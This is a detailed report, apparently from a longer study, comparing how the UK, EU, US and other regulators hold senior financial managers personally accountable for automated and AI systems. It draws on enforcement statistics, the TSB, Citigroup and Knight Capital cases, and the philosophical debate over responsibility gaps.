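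The AI Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so firms need to check which date is in force.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, comes closer to personal accountability. It makes the management body of a bank, insurer or other covered firm ultimately responsible for the risks from its information technology. Members of that body must keep their own knowledge up to date. National authorities can penalise individual members for breaches, subject to the conditions in national law. Most firms must also create a role to monitor technology suppliers or make a senior manager responsible for overseeing the risk from those suppliers.

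But the duty belongs to the management body as a whole, which is the kind of collective responsibility the British regime was meant to replace. The duty is also about keeping systems secure and working. A supplier's update that garbled income data might well count as a technology failure, but a model that worked as designed and treated some applicants unfairly probably would not.

EU banking law has since moved a little towards the British approach. Rules that member states had to apply from January 2026 require banks to keep a statement of each senior manager's duties and a map of how those duties fit together. These documents resemble the British ones, but the rules create no EU-wide duty of responsibility, so the consequences for a named manager still depend largely on national law.

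### The United States

The United States has no general regime that assigns responsibilities to named executives in advance and holds them to a reasonable-steps standard. Regulators start with the misconduct and work back to the people involved, much as British regulators did before 2016. Several narrower rules partly fill the gap.

US securities firms must have a supervisory system and assign each registered employee to a supervisor. The Securities and Exchange Commission can punish someone who "failed reasonably to supervise" another person who broke the securities laws. Supervisors have a statutory defence that British managers lack. They are not liable if the firm had procedures that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation, and if they carried out their own duties under those procedures and had no reason to think that anyone was ignoring the procedures.

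The failure-to-supervise rule is hard to apply to automated systems because it concerns the supervision of another person, and a trading or advice model isn't a person who can violate the securities laws. The Commission would first have to find a human who violated them, perhaps by deploying the model recklessly, and then show that the supervisor failed to supervise that human. If every employee acted with reasonable care and the model still went wrong, this charge would probably not be available. In 2024 FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, issued a reminder that its rules apply to generative AI and that firms' supervision should cover it, but it addressed the reminder to firms rather than individuals.

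Officer certifications are the other main substitute. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company personally certify its financial reports and their evaluation of certain controls. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. A brokerage firm's chief executive certifies each year that the firm has processes for maintaining and testing its compliance policies. A separate rule requires a certification for automated access to markets.

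A certification gives an executive good reason to ask questions before signing, but it applies only to the matters stated in the form. Wrongly refusing 6,000 loans might not make a listed lender's accounts materially false. In that case, the certificate would be accurate and the officers would not be liable under that law.

US banking regulators have broader powers. They can fine or remove bank officers for violations and unsafe practices, but removal requires personal dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. A head of lending who merely trusted her data team too much would probably keep her job in the United States but might lose it in Britain.

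### The regimes compared

The table shows the legal position of an executive whose area includes an automated system. "AI named" refers to rules or guidance for financial firms, or general AI laws that cover them.

| Jurisdiction | Source of the personal duty | Are reasonable steps defined? | What can happen to the person | AI named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Statute and regulators' rules | No statutory list; the FCA lists considerations | Censure, unlimited fine, loss of approval, ban | In guidance and examples |
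| Australia | Statute | Yes, in an open-ended list | Loss of deferred pay, disqualification | In APRA's and ASIC's letters |
| Singapore | Guidance | No | Action under other laws | In guidelines that apply from October 2027 |
| Hong Kong (securities) | Circular, backed by existing law | No | Reprimand, fine, ban | In a circular on language models |
| Ireland | Statute | In outline; guidance adds detail | Fine of up to €1 million, disqualification | Through the EU AI Act |
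| South Korea | Statute | No; considerable care can reduce the penalty | From a warning to dismissal | In the AI Basic Act, which binds businesses |
| European Union | Resilience rules, for the management body | No | Penalties under national law | In the AI Act, which mainly binds firms |
| United States | Separate supervision and certification rules | A defence for securities supervisors | Fine, ban or removal; prison for knowingly false certification | In FINRA's reminder to firms |

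## How often are senior managers sanctioned?

British regulators seldom sanction senior managers, and hardly ever for poor oversight, the failing that matters most when an automated system makes the decisions. The fullest figures are in the FCA's answers to two freedom of information requests. *Reference Case Number: FOI8715* covers March 2016, when the regime began, to March 2022, and *Reference Case Number: FOI11771* covers January 2022 to about October 2024. The table combines their figures for senior managers and counts the three overlapping months once.

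| FCA investigations into senior managers | March 2016 to March 2022 | April 2022 to about October 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 71 | 19 | 90 |
| Closed | 24 | 29 | 53 |
| Closed without formal action | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Closed with a fine or public censure | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Closed with a ban or loss of approval | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Closed with an undertaking (a written promise to do or stop something) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
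| Suspected breach of the regime dropped along the way | 0 | 2 | 2 |

About 85% of the closed cases ended without formal action, and only five of the 53 ended in a fine, censure or ban.

*A View From The Exchange* (2025), by the law firm Ashurst, reports that the FCA opened seven new cases against senior managers between November 2024 and July 2025, three of them against chief executives, after opening one in the first ten months of 2024. That brings the total to about 97 investigations in a little over nine years. When the FCA gave an earlier count, it said the regime covered 811 banks, building societies and credit unions, 546 insurers and about 48,000 other firms, which works out to roughly one investigation for every 500 firms.

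These totals are approximate. The openings and closures in the two answers imply that 37 cases were still open in late 2024, but the FCA reported 23. It also reported 14 new investigations into senior managers in 2021, but according to Financial Reporter's *FCA's SMCR investigations halve, despite extension to almost 50,000 firms* (2021), an earlier answer gave a total of six new investigations under the whole regime by mid-November. The FCA may have counted investigations in some answers and the people under investigation in others. Even so, no plausible correction would raise the number of sanctions from a handful to dozens. The totals also exclude cases that the PRA brought alone, including those against TSB's former chief information officer and against Hunter of Wyelands Bank.

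In Australia, the best-known investigation under BEAR also ended without a sanction. APRA examined whether Westpac or its executives had broken the rules over failures in money-laundering controls, and closed the case in March 2021. One case is not enough to calculate a sanction rate and compare it with Britain's.

### How long cases take

The law firm HSF Kramer (2025) reports that the FCA told a House of Lords committee that investigations it closed in 2023/24 had lasted 42 months on average. Ashurst gives an average of 62 months for the 101 investigations closed between November 2024 and July 2025. Both figures cover investigations of every kind, and the second is probably high because the FCA was clearing its oldest cases.

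Newer cases may well finish faster. The FCA reports in its 2025/26 enforcement data that, between July 2024 and March 2026, ten operations reached a public outcome within 16 months. (An operation can include investigations into several firms and people.) But of the 36 operations it closed in 2025/26, 15 had lasted more than five years.

Delays like these can make it harder to investigate a case about an automated system. If the FCA opened an investigation into the lender's head of consumer lending today and took 62 months, it would finish in early 2032. By then the lender would probably have replaced the model more than once, and the supplier might no longer have the version that misread people's income. The investigators would depend on whatever test results and logs the lender had kept.

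### What the sanctions were for

Most of the recent sanctions against senior people in finance concern dishonesty or a lack of integrity. In October 2026 the FCA banned Jeffrey Dawkins, former chief executive of Vector Wealth, and fined him almost £270,000. He had dishonestly acted as a front for a disqualified director who used the company to sell high-risk bonds, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA bans and fines ex-CEO after misconduct led to £4m losses* (2026). Two months earlier it banned Paul Taylor, former chief executive of Blue Horizon Asset Management, and fined him almost £500,000 over false claims in bids to buy a bank and a football club (Professional Adviser, *CEO banned and fined over fake claims*, 2026).

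The Upper Tribunal has supported the FCA in such cases. In September 2026 it upheld the ban on the hedge fund manager Crispin Odey and found that he lacked integrity (FCA, *Upper Tribunal upholds Crispin Odey ban*, 2026). He also failed to overturn a £1.8 million fine (Ward-Brennan, *Crispin Odey loses appeal to overturn lifetime financial services ban*, 2026). The Tribunal also upheld the ban on Edmund Rowland, former London chief executive of Banque Havilland, and set his fine at £352,000. The bank had drawn up a plan to devalue Qatar's currency through manipulative trading (FCA, *Upper Tribunal finds that Banque Havilland devised a plan*).

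Some of these cases fall outside the SM&CR because the FCA still applies the earlier rules to misconduct that predates it. One example is Kasim Garipoglu, a chief executive who misled the regulator and encouraged his staff to disregard compliance (Simmons & Simmons, *SMCR+ View*, 2026).

The regime's most prominent case is Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, whom regulators have penalised twice. In May 2018 the FCA and PRA fined him a total of £642,430 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter criticising a senior recruit. They found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but did not find that he had been dishonest.

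Staley's second, more serious case concerned a letter he approved from Barclays to the FCA, which contained misleading statements about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and when they were last in contact. The FCA found that he had breached the conduct rules on integrity, openness with regulators and disclosure. The Upper Tribunal upheld his ban from senior roles on 26 June 2025, as Mishcon de Reya's *Upper Tribunal upholds FCA's prohibition against Jes Staley* (2025) reports. According to Clifford Chance (2026), the Tribunal reduced his fine to £1.1 million because Barclays had withheld deferred shares from him. Neither case was about how Staley supervised the bank's business.

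Several other cases concern what a manager failed to tell the regulator. The FCA has decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, chief executive of BancTrust, £99,600 for allegedly not reporting an American investigation and sanction, or the freezing of his Venezuelan bank accounts. He has referred the case to the Upper Tribunal. Simmons & Simmons compare it with the second Staley case and with the FCA's action against Kristo Käärmann, head of the payments company Wise.

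Disclosure cases are relatively easy to prove because the regulator already knows what it was told. It does not have to work out what a competent manager would have noticed in a large, complicated business.

Cases about failure to oversee are the smallest group. The clearest examples under the regime are the two PRA cases, against TSB's former chief information officer and Hunter. Oversight cases are also a minority of FCA investigations. Of the 23 senior manager cases open in late 2024, the FCA recorded honesty, integrity or reputation as the main issue in seven, "Senior Manager failings" in three, and systems and controls in another three. The six cases in the last two categories may not all be about supervision, because the labels are broad.

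### The Woodford case

The FCA applied the older principles for approved persons, not the SM&CR, to Neil Woodford, though his case is often mentioned alongside these. Woodford ran a popular investment fund that stopped letting investors withdraw their money in June 2019. The FCA's *Decision Notice* (2025) covers his conduct from July 2018 until that suspension, and the SM&CR did not apply to firms like his until December 2019.

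The FCA decided to fine the fund manager Neil Woodford £5,888,800 and ban him from senior roles and from managing funds for retail investors. It also decided to fine his company £40 million. Both have taken their cases to the Upper Tribunal, so the findings are provisional, as the FCA acknowledges. In October 2025, Woodford was likely to wait more than a year to present his case (Coyle and Gerace, 2025, *Star fund manager Woodford faces year wait to appeal UK fine*).

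The case is still relevant because the alleged failing could easily occur with an AI system. Investors were entitled to their money within four business days, yet the share of the fund's securities that it could sell within seven days fell from 18% to 8% in under a year. The company monitored this risk with a set of metrics, triggers and limits. In the FCA's view, Woodford thought his job was to stay within the limits, not to ask whether they were right, and he questioned them only when they got in the way of his investment strategy. It said he assumed that the risk and compliance teams had made sure the limits were right and would tell him anything he needed to know.

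A head of lending who checks only that every indicator on the model's dashboard is green would make the same mistake. If the Tribunal agrees with the FCA, its decision should be a useful guide to oversight under the present regime too, because the older test was also based on what was reasonable in the circumstances. The comparison is imperfect because Woodford chose the fund's investments himself, so the FCA is criticising his own decisions as well as his supervision.

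### Why there are so few sanctions

Some critics think the regime is weak. Lawther (2020) reports in *Is the Senior Managers & Certification Regime ‘fit for purpose’?* that it had produced 34 investigations and one fine by September 2020. A year later the consultancy Bovill said the regime "currently lacks bite" (Financial Reporter). Susan Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption accused the FCA of "still dropping the ball on its enforcement" (City AM, *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*). Ashurst suspects that the senior managers in the latest investigations work mainly at smaller firms. If so, executives at the largest banks face even less risk of sanction than the totals suggest.

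Others would say that the regime works mostly out of public view. Linklaters says the FCA favours supervisory intervention, with full investigations only for the most serious suspected harm. The FCA's category of "no formal enforcement action" includes cases in which supervisors acted instead, so some of those 45 managers may have faced consequences that the public didn't see. The FCA has also made insurers' senior managers attest that they will strengthen their controls.

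There is less evidence of private pressure on individuals than on firms. In 2025/26 the FCA agreed 369 voluntary requirements, undertakings and directions with firms. But in the last two years it has not used its own power to vary a senior manager's approval, which lets it restrict what that person may do. Supervisors can still put informal pressure on a manager, and a firm can quietly move someone to another job, but these figures would not include either.

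A third explanation is that fault is hard to prove. The regulator has to show that the manager did too little, and it failed to show this in the Pottage case. This would explain why disclosure cases succeed while oversight cases are rare. But the FCA's priorities could produce the same pattern. Over three-quarters of its enforcement work is on financial crime, which yields more cases about dishonesty than about supervision.

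The FCA's leaders have blamed poor selection of cases. Its chair, Ashley Alder, told the Lords committee in 2024 that the "triaging process was not as firm as it should be" and that the regulator had investigated almost everything that came in. HSF Kramer (2024) calculated that 93% of senior manager cases with a recorded outcome since 2022 had ended without action. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, wanted no more than a third of cases to end that way.

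The FCA has probably become better at selecting cases since then. This reduces the number that close without enforcement action, but does not by itself produce more sanctions. Across all operations, the share closing with enforcement action rose from 42% in 2024/25 to 56% in 2025/26, but the number fell from 34 to 20 because the FCA closed far fewer operations.

The FCA could settle much of this argument by publishing anonymised reasons for each closure. If in most of the 45 cases the firm had clearly broken a rule but investigators could not show that the manager had failed to take reasonable steps, that would point to the legal standard as the explanation. If many cases were closed for lack of staff despite good evidence, that would support the critics. Records of supervisory action would not be enough to support the preventive explanation, which also predicts fewer later breaches in the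 areas those managers run. The FCA puts weak evidence and supervisory action under the same heading, so outsiders cannot tell which was more common.

The difficulty of proving fault is probably part of the reason senior managers are rarely sanctioned, since it best explains why so few of the sanctions that do occur concern oversight. The published figures don't show how much it contributes.

### Has anyone been sanctioned over AI?

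As of early December 2026, no British regulator appears to have publicly sanctioned a senior manager over an AI system. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) treats such a case as a future risk and suggests that the target could be a chief technology officer, a chief risk officer or any senior manager overseeing technology, risk or compliance. It also argues that AI failures can be as serious as the IT failures on which regulators already act.

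The lack of cases is weak evidence that managers are unlikely to be sanctioned, because enforcement is slow. If a model adopted in 2024 began harming customers that year and the FCA opened an investigation in 2025, a decision might not appear until 2030. There would be few public cases by now even if the FCA were pursuing every suspected failure.

The first such case could come from the FCA's growing work on harm to consumers. It opened 12 operations of that type in 2025/26, up from two the year before. The 23 operations of all types that it opened between June and December 2025 covered subjects such as inadequate oversight of systems, mishandled insurance claims and possible breaches of the Consumer Duty, according to Simmons & Simmons. Six of the 23 concerned only individuals, and the FCA had not publicly announced any of those. An investigation into a lending model that wrongly refused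 6,000 people would fit easily among these operations.

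## Who was held responsible when an automated system failed?

The closest precedents for an AI case are failures of ordinary software. TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform that did not work properly. A trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of shares but created a basket worth $444 billion. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended trades. Regulators fined all three firms, but the only senior manager known to have paid a fine over these failures is TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca.

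### TSB's new platform

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a new version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, were to design, build and run this platform with 85 subcontractors. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) to TSB, SABIS had no experience of managing British subcontractors, and TSB could not practically reverse the move once the customer data had been transferred.

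TSB first planned to move to the new platform in November 2017. When it became clear the platform would not be ready, the bank publicly announced a new date of early 2018, almost a month before it had finished the new plan. Work soon fell behind again, and TSB departed from some of its own testing principles to keep to an April date. In the last few weeks it also accepted SABIS's proposal to test only one of the two data centres, although the platform would run on both at once. TSB's IT department saw no risk in this, so it did not document or escalate the decision.

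TSB made the switch over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. Some online sessions failed because of errors in how the two data centres worked together, which the missing test might have revealed. The disruption affected 1.9 million of TSB's 5.2 million customers, and the bank took until December to resolve it.

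TSB paid customers £32.7 million in compensation, according to The Malaysian Insight's *UK fines TSB Bank nearly £50 million for IT fail* (2022). In December 2022 the FCA fined the bank £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million. Without a discount for settling, the fines would have totalled £69.5 million, according to the Bank of England. In April 2023, five years after the switch, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620.

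### What Abarca signed

There was little doubt that Abarca was in charge of the migration. He designed and managed it, and he was responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish company he had led as chief executive before joining TSB in October 2015. The bank's risk register also listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause "operational instability". He held SMF18, a function for senior executives who run an area of the business but have no other senior management function.

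The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca discusses at length a letter that SABIS sent him on 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the switch. SABIS reported early test results and wrote that it felt "comfortable" that the few remaining tests would reveal no cause for concern. It had asked four critical subcontractors the day before to confirm that they were ready, and three had done so. The fourth confirmed on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its right to a copy of the Lloyds system. All but one of these assurances carried caveats about unfinished tests or tasks. At the time, TSB received only SABIS's description of the subcontractors' confirmations.

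On 17 April Abarca signed a statement for a 972-page memo recommending that TSB go ahead. The heads of other departments signed identical statements about their own areas, but his had an extra paragraph, which repeated SABIS's expectation that it would be ready and added: "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." SABIS's letter was in an online data room but not in the board's papers, so the directors relied on his opinion of it.

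The PRA found that the assurances from SABIS and its subcontractors were partly expectations and good intentions, when Abarca needed facts about what they had finished. He knew some tests were outstanding, but he did not ask for an updated letter or further formal confirmation from the subcontractors before the board's final decision on 18 April. He also did not find out whether SABIS had examined the subcontractors' assurances critically or merely passed them on.

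Abarca also had reasons to be doubtful. TSB had moved a few services to the new platform early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and they had run into problems. He did not ensure that TSB then formally reassessed whether SABIS could cope with the rest of the services. In a monthly report in October 2017, the chief risk officer had warned the board that TSB still did not understand the risks in SABIS's supply chain, and the bank had not fully dealt with this by April 2018. The subcontractors' contracts met the PRA's outsourcing rules, but the PRA did not accept that Abarca could rely on that.

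The PRA concluded that Abarca's conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for a chief information officer in his position. John Pottage won his case partly because his actions fell within such a range. Abarca would probably have found it harder to argue the same, because asking for an updated letter would have been a tiny burden compared with the harm at stake. But he settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning.

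Better checks might not have prevented the failure, because SABIS might well have expressed the same confidence in a second letter. The PRA considered that Abarca's failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but it did not have to prove that further questions would have prevented the failure. The conduct rule it applied required him to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB complied with the PRA's rules.

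The PRA set the fine at 15% of the £777,357 that Abarca earned in the previous tax year, which came to £116,600, less 30% because he settled. It did not find that he was dishonest or reckless, which shows that a regulator can fine an executive just for believing a supplier too readily.

The PRA fined Abarca for his own supervision of SABIS and his own assurance to the board. It did not list the untested data centre among his failings, although his department had agreed to the shortcut. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* notes that the case leaves open whether a senior manager might be liable for the failings of more junior staff. This matters for AI because a senior manager will seldom have built a model or run its tests.

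### Would the same reasoning apply to an AI supplier?

If the lender's supplier of credit records wrote to the head of consumer lending that it was confident its new format would cause no problems, the letter would have the same weakness as the one from SABIS. On the PRA's reasoning, she should find out which tests the supplier has finished, what the results were and whether anyone at the lender has checked them. WilmerHale similarly warns that firms risk enforcement if they rely on AI vendors' assurances without independent challenge. Most British firms surveyed in 2026 relied mainly on such assurances, so many could have this problem.

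The comparison with TSB is weaker in some respects. Abarca's case depended on the PRA's outsourcing rules, which don't apply to a lender that only the FCA supervises. A firm that buys a finished model also may not have outsourced anything in the legal sense. The FCA would have to rely on other rules, such as those on systems and controls, but its guidance on delegation would still support the same expectation.

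Abarca was also unusually well placed to get answers from SABIS, which belonged to the same group as TSB, was building the platform specially for the bank, and included a company he used to run. A lender that rents a model from a large technology company may not get answers to the same questions.

TSB faced one large, irreversible decision on a date it knew in advance, and the PRA expected care in proportion to that risk. An AI supplier might change its model every few weeks, and no manager could investigate each change as thoroughly as a bank should investigate a new platform. The TSB case is a good guide to approving a new lending model or a major update, but it is of little use for judging how closely a manager must examine frequent minor updates.

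The biggest difference is that an AI supplier's assurance can be factual and complete but still be inadequate. With SABIS, the question was whether it had finished its tests. A model supplier might finish every test and report the results truthfully, yet never have tested the model on people like the lender's customers. A manager could do everything the PRA wanted of Abarca and still miss that gap.

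### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the order screen's field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the basket's value. At almost $7,700 a unit, this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the trader did not notice the error. One box on the screen normally displayed the basket's value, which the system calculated by multiplying the number of units by the price. A data feed was down that morning, so the system used a default price of −1. The box displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

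A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. The trader overrode all the less serious ones with a single click. The warning about the size of the whole basket gave no figure, again because of the missing data. A final box displayed the total, by then $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Citigroup had other controls, including "hard blocks" that a trader could not override. These stopped $248 billion of the orders, but they applied only to extremely large orders in individual stocks. The firm's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a block there would have prevented the incident.

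An algorithm then began selling the remaining shares in small portions, as Citigroup had designed it to. Automatic limits suspended most of these orders. One limit was supposed to suspend trading in a stock if its price moved too far, but staff had loosened it from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

Human monitoring was no better. The team that usually watched these trades was away, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about very large orders. Staff on that desk were phoning other desks and checking the news to find out why European markets were falling. A second team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). That team raised the incident by email 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and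 cancelled the order. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the PRA.

Both regulators imposed these penalties on the firm alone. The FCA does not name the trader, and its account of that morning mentions a senior manager only once, as the unnamed person who told the covering desk that Citigroup was involved.

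There were some grounds for a case against an individual. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls, its internal auditors had found weaknesses, and a trading error in May 2018 had already cost the firm $2.7 million. The PRA also expects firms to identify the senior managers responsible for algorithmic trading, so those managers should not have been difficult to find.

But any such manager would have had a reasonable defence. Citigroup had fixed a large majority of the problems its auditors and risk staff had reported, and was keeping the PRA informed about the rest. Separate teams traded, ran the systems and monitored the orders, so each manager could have argued that a colleague's control should have caught the error. A regulator might well have found it easier to prove that the controls as a whole were inadequate than that one person had done too little.

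The FCA's treatment of the pop-up is relevant to any AI system that needs human approval. The trader made the original mistake and dismissed the warnings, but the FCA blamed Citigroup for a poorly designed alert that people could override without reading. If the lender asked an underwriter to approve hundreds of refusals on one screen, its senior managers would struggle to blame the underwriter for failing to catch the mistaken ones.

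### Knight Capital's certificate

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. In late July 2012 it was installing new software on the servers that sent its orders to the market, and a technician missed one of the eight. The new software reused a setting that had once activated a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to this function when an order was complete, and did not test the function afterwards.

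On 1 August, customers' orders activated the old function on the eighth server. The function did not detect when it had bought or sold enough, so it kept sending orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reports that 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute.

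Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a system behaving abnormally. While its technicians looked for the cause, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers malfunction too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails referring to the problem. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

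Knight settled with the SEC in October 2013 for $12 million. It also accepted a censure and had to hire an independent consultant, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The law firm Seward & Kissel notes that the case was the SEC's first under the market-access rule it adopted in 2010. Under that rule, brokers with direct market access must have controls against erroneous orders, and their chief executives must certify every year that the controls comply.

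Less than five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC found that this was not equivalent to certifying that the controls complied. The chief executive had not noticed the error and believed that the certificate met the requirement. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake.

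Correct wording would not have helped much, because the certificate would then have been untrue, even though nine people would have signed it in good faith. Knight's staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the system that sent out the orders malfunctioned. They were also still adding important systems to the written description of the controls, and the chief executive knew that revisions were pending.

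The SEC treated the defective certificate as a violation by Knight and did not charge the chief executive in its order. The SEC first charged a chief executive over such a certificate in December 2016. He was Paul Davis, who ran Wilson-Davis, a broker in Utah. Davis had signed without being familiar with the rule, knowing who at the firm was responsible for complying with it, or making reasonable inquiries about the annual review (SEC (2016)). He agreed to pay $25,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

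Much of the Wilson-Davis case was about improper short selling, and no computer had malfunctioned. According to Patel's *SEC Settles Charges against Broker-Dealer Personnel for Violating Market Structure Rules*, the firm had no controls to block orders above set limits, though its head trader watched the trading as it happened. Patel considered the case against the individuals straightforward.

Knight's chief executive at least received a report and supporting statements before signing, while Davis made almost no effort to find out whether his certificate was true. Abarca obtained an assurance but did not test it. The PRA therefore seems to have set a higher standard for Abarca than the SEC needed to apply to Davis, but two settled cases under different rules are not enough to show that Britain is generally stricter.

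### Recent cases over lending and trading models

The American case closest to the lender's is a July 2025 settlement between the Massachusetts attorney general and Earnest, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its AI underwriting for unfair results and that Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants were at risk of being refused or charged more. Earnest paid $2.5 million, and the settlement penalised no executive.

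In January 2025 two companies in the Two Sigma investment group agreed to pay the SEC $90 million over poor oversight of the group's trading models. The group's staff had recognised by 2019 that the models were vulnerable to unauthorised changes, but the group did not fix the problem until 2023. In the meantime an employee altered more than a dozen models. The SEC found that the companies had failed to supervise him, and it later sued him for fraud.

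Regulators have also penalised individuals for lying about AI. In October 2024 the SEC settled with the owner and a board member of Rimar Capital over false claims that the firm used AI to trade. The case is more like the British dishonesty cases than one about failing to supervise a system.

### The pattern so far

| Case | What went wrong | Penalty for the firm | Action against individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
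| TSB | A new platform failed after the bank relied too much on its supplier | £48.65 million | Chief information officer fined £81,620 |
| Citigroup | Weak controls let a mistyped order through | £61.6 million | None in the two notices |
| Knight Capital | Old code sent millions of unwanted orders | $12 million | None in the order |
| Wilson-Davis | Improper short selling and missing controls | Firm contested the charges in 2016 | Chief executive paid $25,000; two others paid penalties of $50,000 each |
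| Earnest | Alleged failure to test AI underwriting for unfair results | $2.5 million | None in the settlement |
| Two Sigma | Models left open to unauthorised changes | $90 million | Former employee sued for fraud |

The scale of the harm does not predict whether regulators penalise an executive. Knight lost $460 million and nearly failed to meet its capital requirements, yet the SEC charged only the firm. Abarca and Davis, the two senior people penalised for poor oversight, had each signed a personal assurance without making adequate inquiries.

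A signed assurance makes the regulator's job easier because it can compare what the executive stated with the evidence the executive had at the time, instead of reconstructing everything a competent manager would have noticed over several years. If this pattern continues, the manager most at risk over AI will be one who approves a model based only on the supplier's claims. The regulator might find it easier to pursue the lender's head of consumer lending for signing a careless approval than for four months of weak monitoring, even if the weak monitoring did more harm.

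This conclusion is tentative because it rests on very few cases. Abarca and Davis worked in different countries under different rules, and both settled. Regulators may also have investigated executives at the other firms and either found that they had acted reasonably or lacked the evidence to prove otherwise.

The best-known failures were easy to notice because customers could not reach their money or share prices suddenly moved. A regulator may never hear of a model that wrongly refuses 50 people a day. At TSB, Citigroup and Knight, investigators found ordinary mistakes in configuration, data entry or installation. With a complex AI model, they may find a harmful result but be unable to identify a mistake that caused it.

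## Is it fair to blame a person for a system no one can fully predict?

Suppose the FCA investigates a lending model that harmed customers and finds nothing a competent team would have done differently. It would seem unfair to blame the head of consumer lending. Nobody can blame the model either because, as Mills notes, AI systems have no legal personality and nobody can sue or prosecute them. Philosophers call this absence of anyone to blame a responsibility gap.

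### The argument for a gap

The term comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument has five steps:

1. People are fairly responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control, because the manual states what the machine will do. By switching it on, she accepts responsibility for that behaviour. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible.
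3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do in a given case.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be fairly responsible.
5. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. The gap will therefore grow.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings and has to make some errors to learn. Matthias concludes that statistics can't make such an error foreseeable, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out an error by this one.

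The lender's 6,000 wrongful refusals don't fit this argument. Its data team made an ordinary mistake when it set the model to use salaries but not dividends, and a simple comparison would have revealed it. The third step would fit better if the model retrained every night on new repayment data. Over several weeks, it might start to rate people with irregular paydays as bad risks, although nobody programmed it to.

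### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias was mainly concerned with blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four problems, and the Mills Review cites it when discussing how autonomous systems strain accountability. The paper also points out that even systems that don't learn can cause responsibility gaps. Large organisations have long produced such gaps, because many people each contribute a little to a bad result.

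| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | The model learns a harmful pattern that nobody could reasonably have predicted |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to each other | An underwriter can't tell her manager why she agreed with a refusal |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | None directly at a private lender, though power moves in a similar way from underwriters to data staff and suppliers |
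| Active responsibility | People who know they must prevent harm, and are able and willing to do so | The data team assumes that fairness is the compliance department's job |

An accountability regime mainly addresses active responsibility, because it tells a named person in advance what to look after. It also requires her to explain her actions to a regulator. But naming someone in a Statement of Responsibilities can't make her blameworthy for something that wasn't her fault.

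Mills writes that individuals remain accountable for outcomes even when parts of a model's behaviour are outside their direct control. This is fair if "accountable" means that the manager has to explain what she did, but unfair if it means that the regulator should punish her whatever her explanation. The reasonable-steps test is supposed to keep these two meanings separate.

### The moral crumple zone

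When responsibility is unclear, people may also blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator nearest to a complex automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the system, even if that person barely controlled it.

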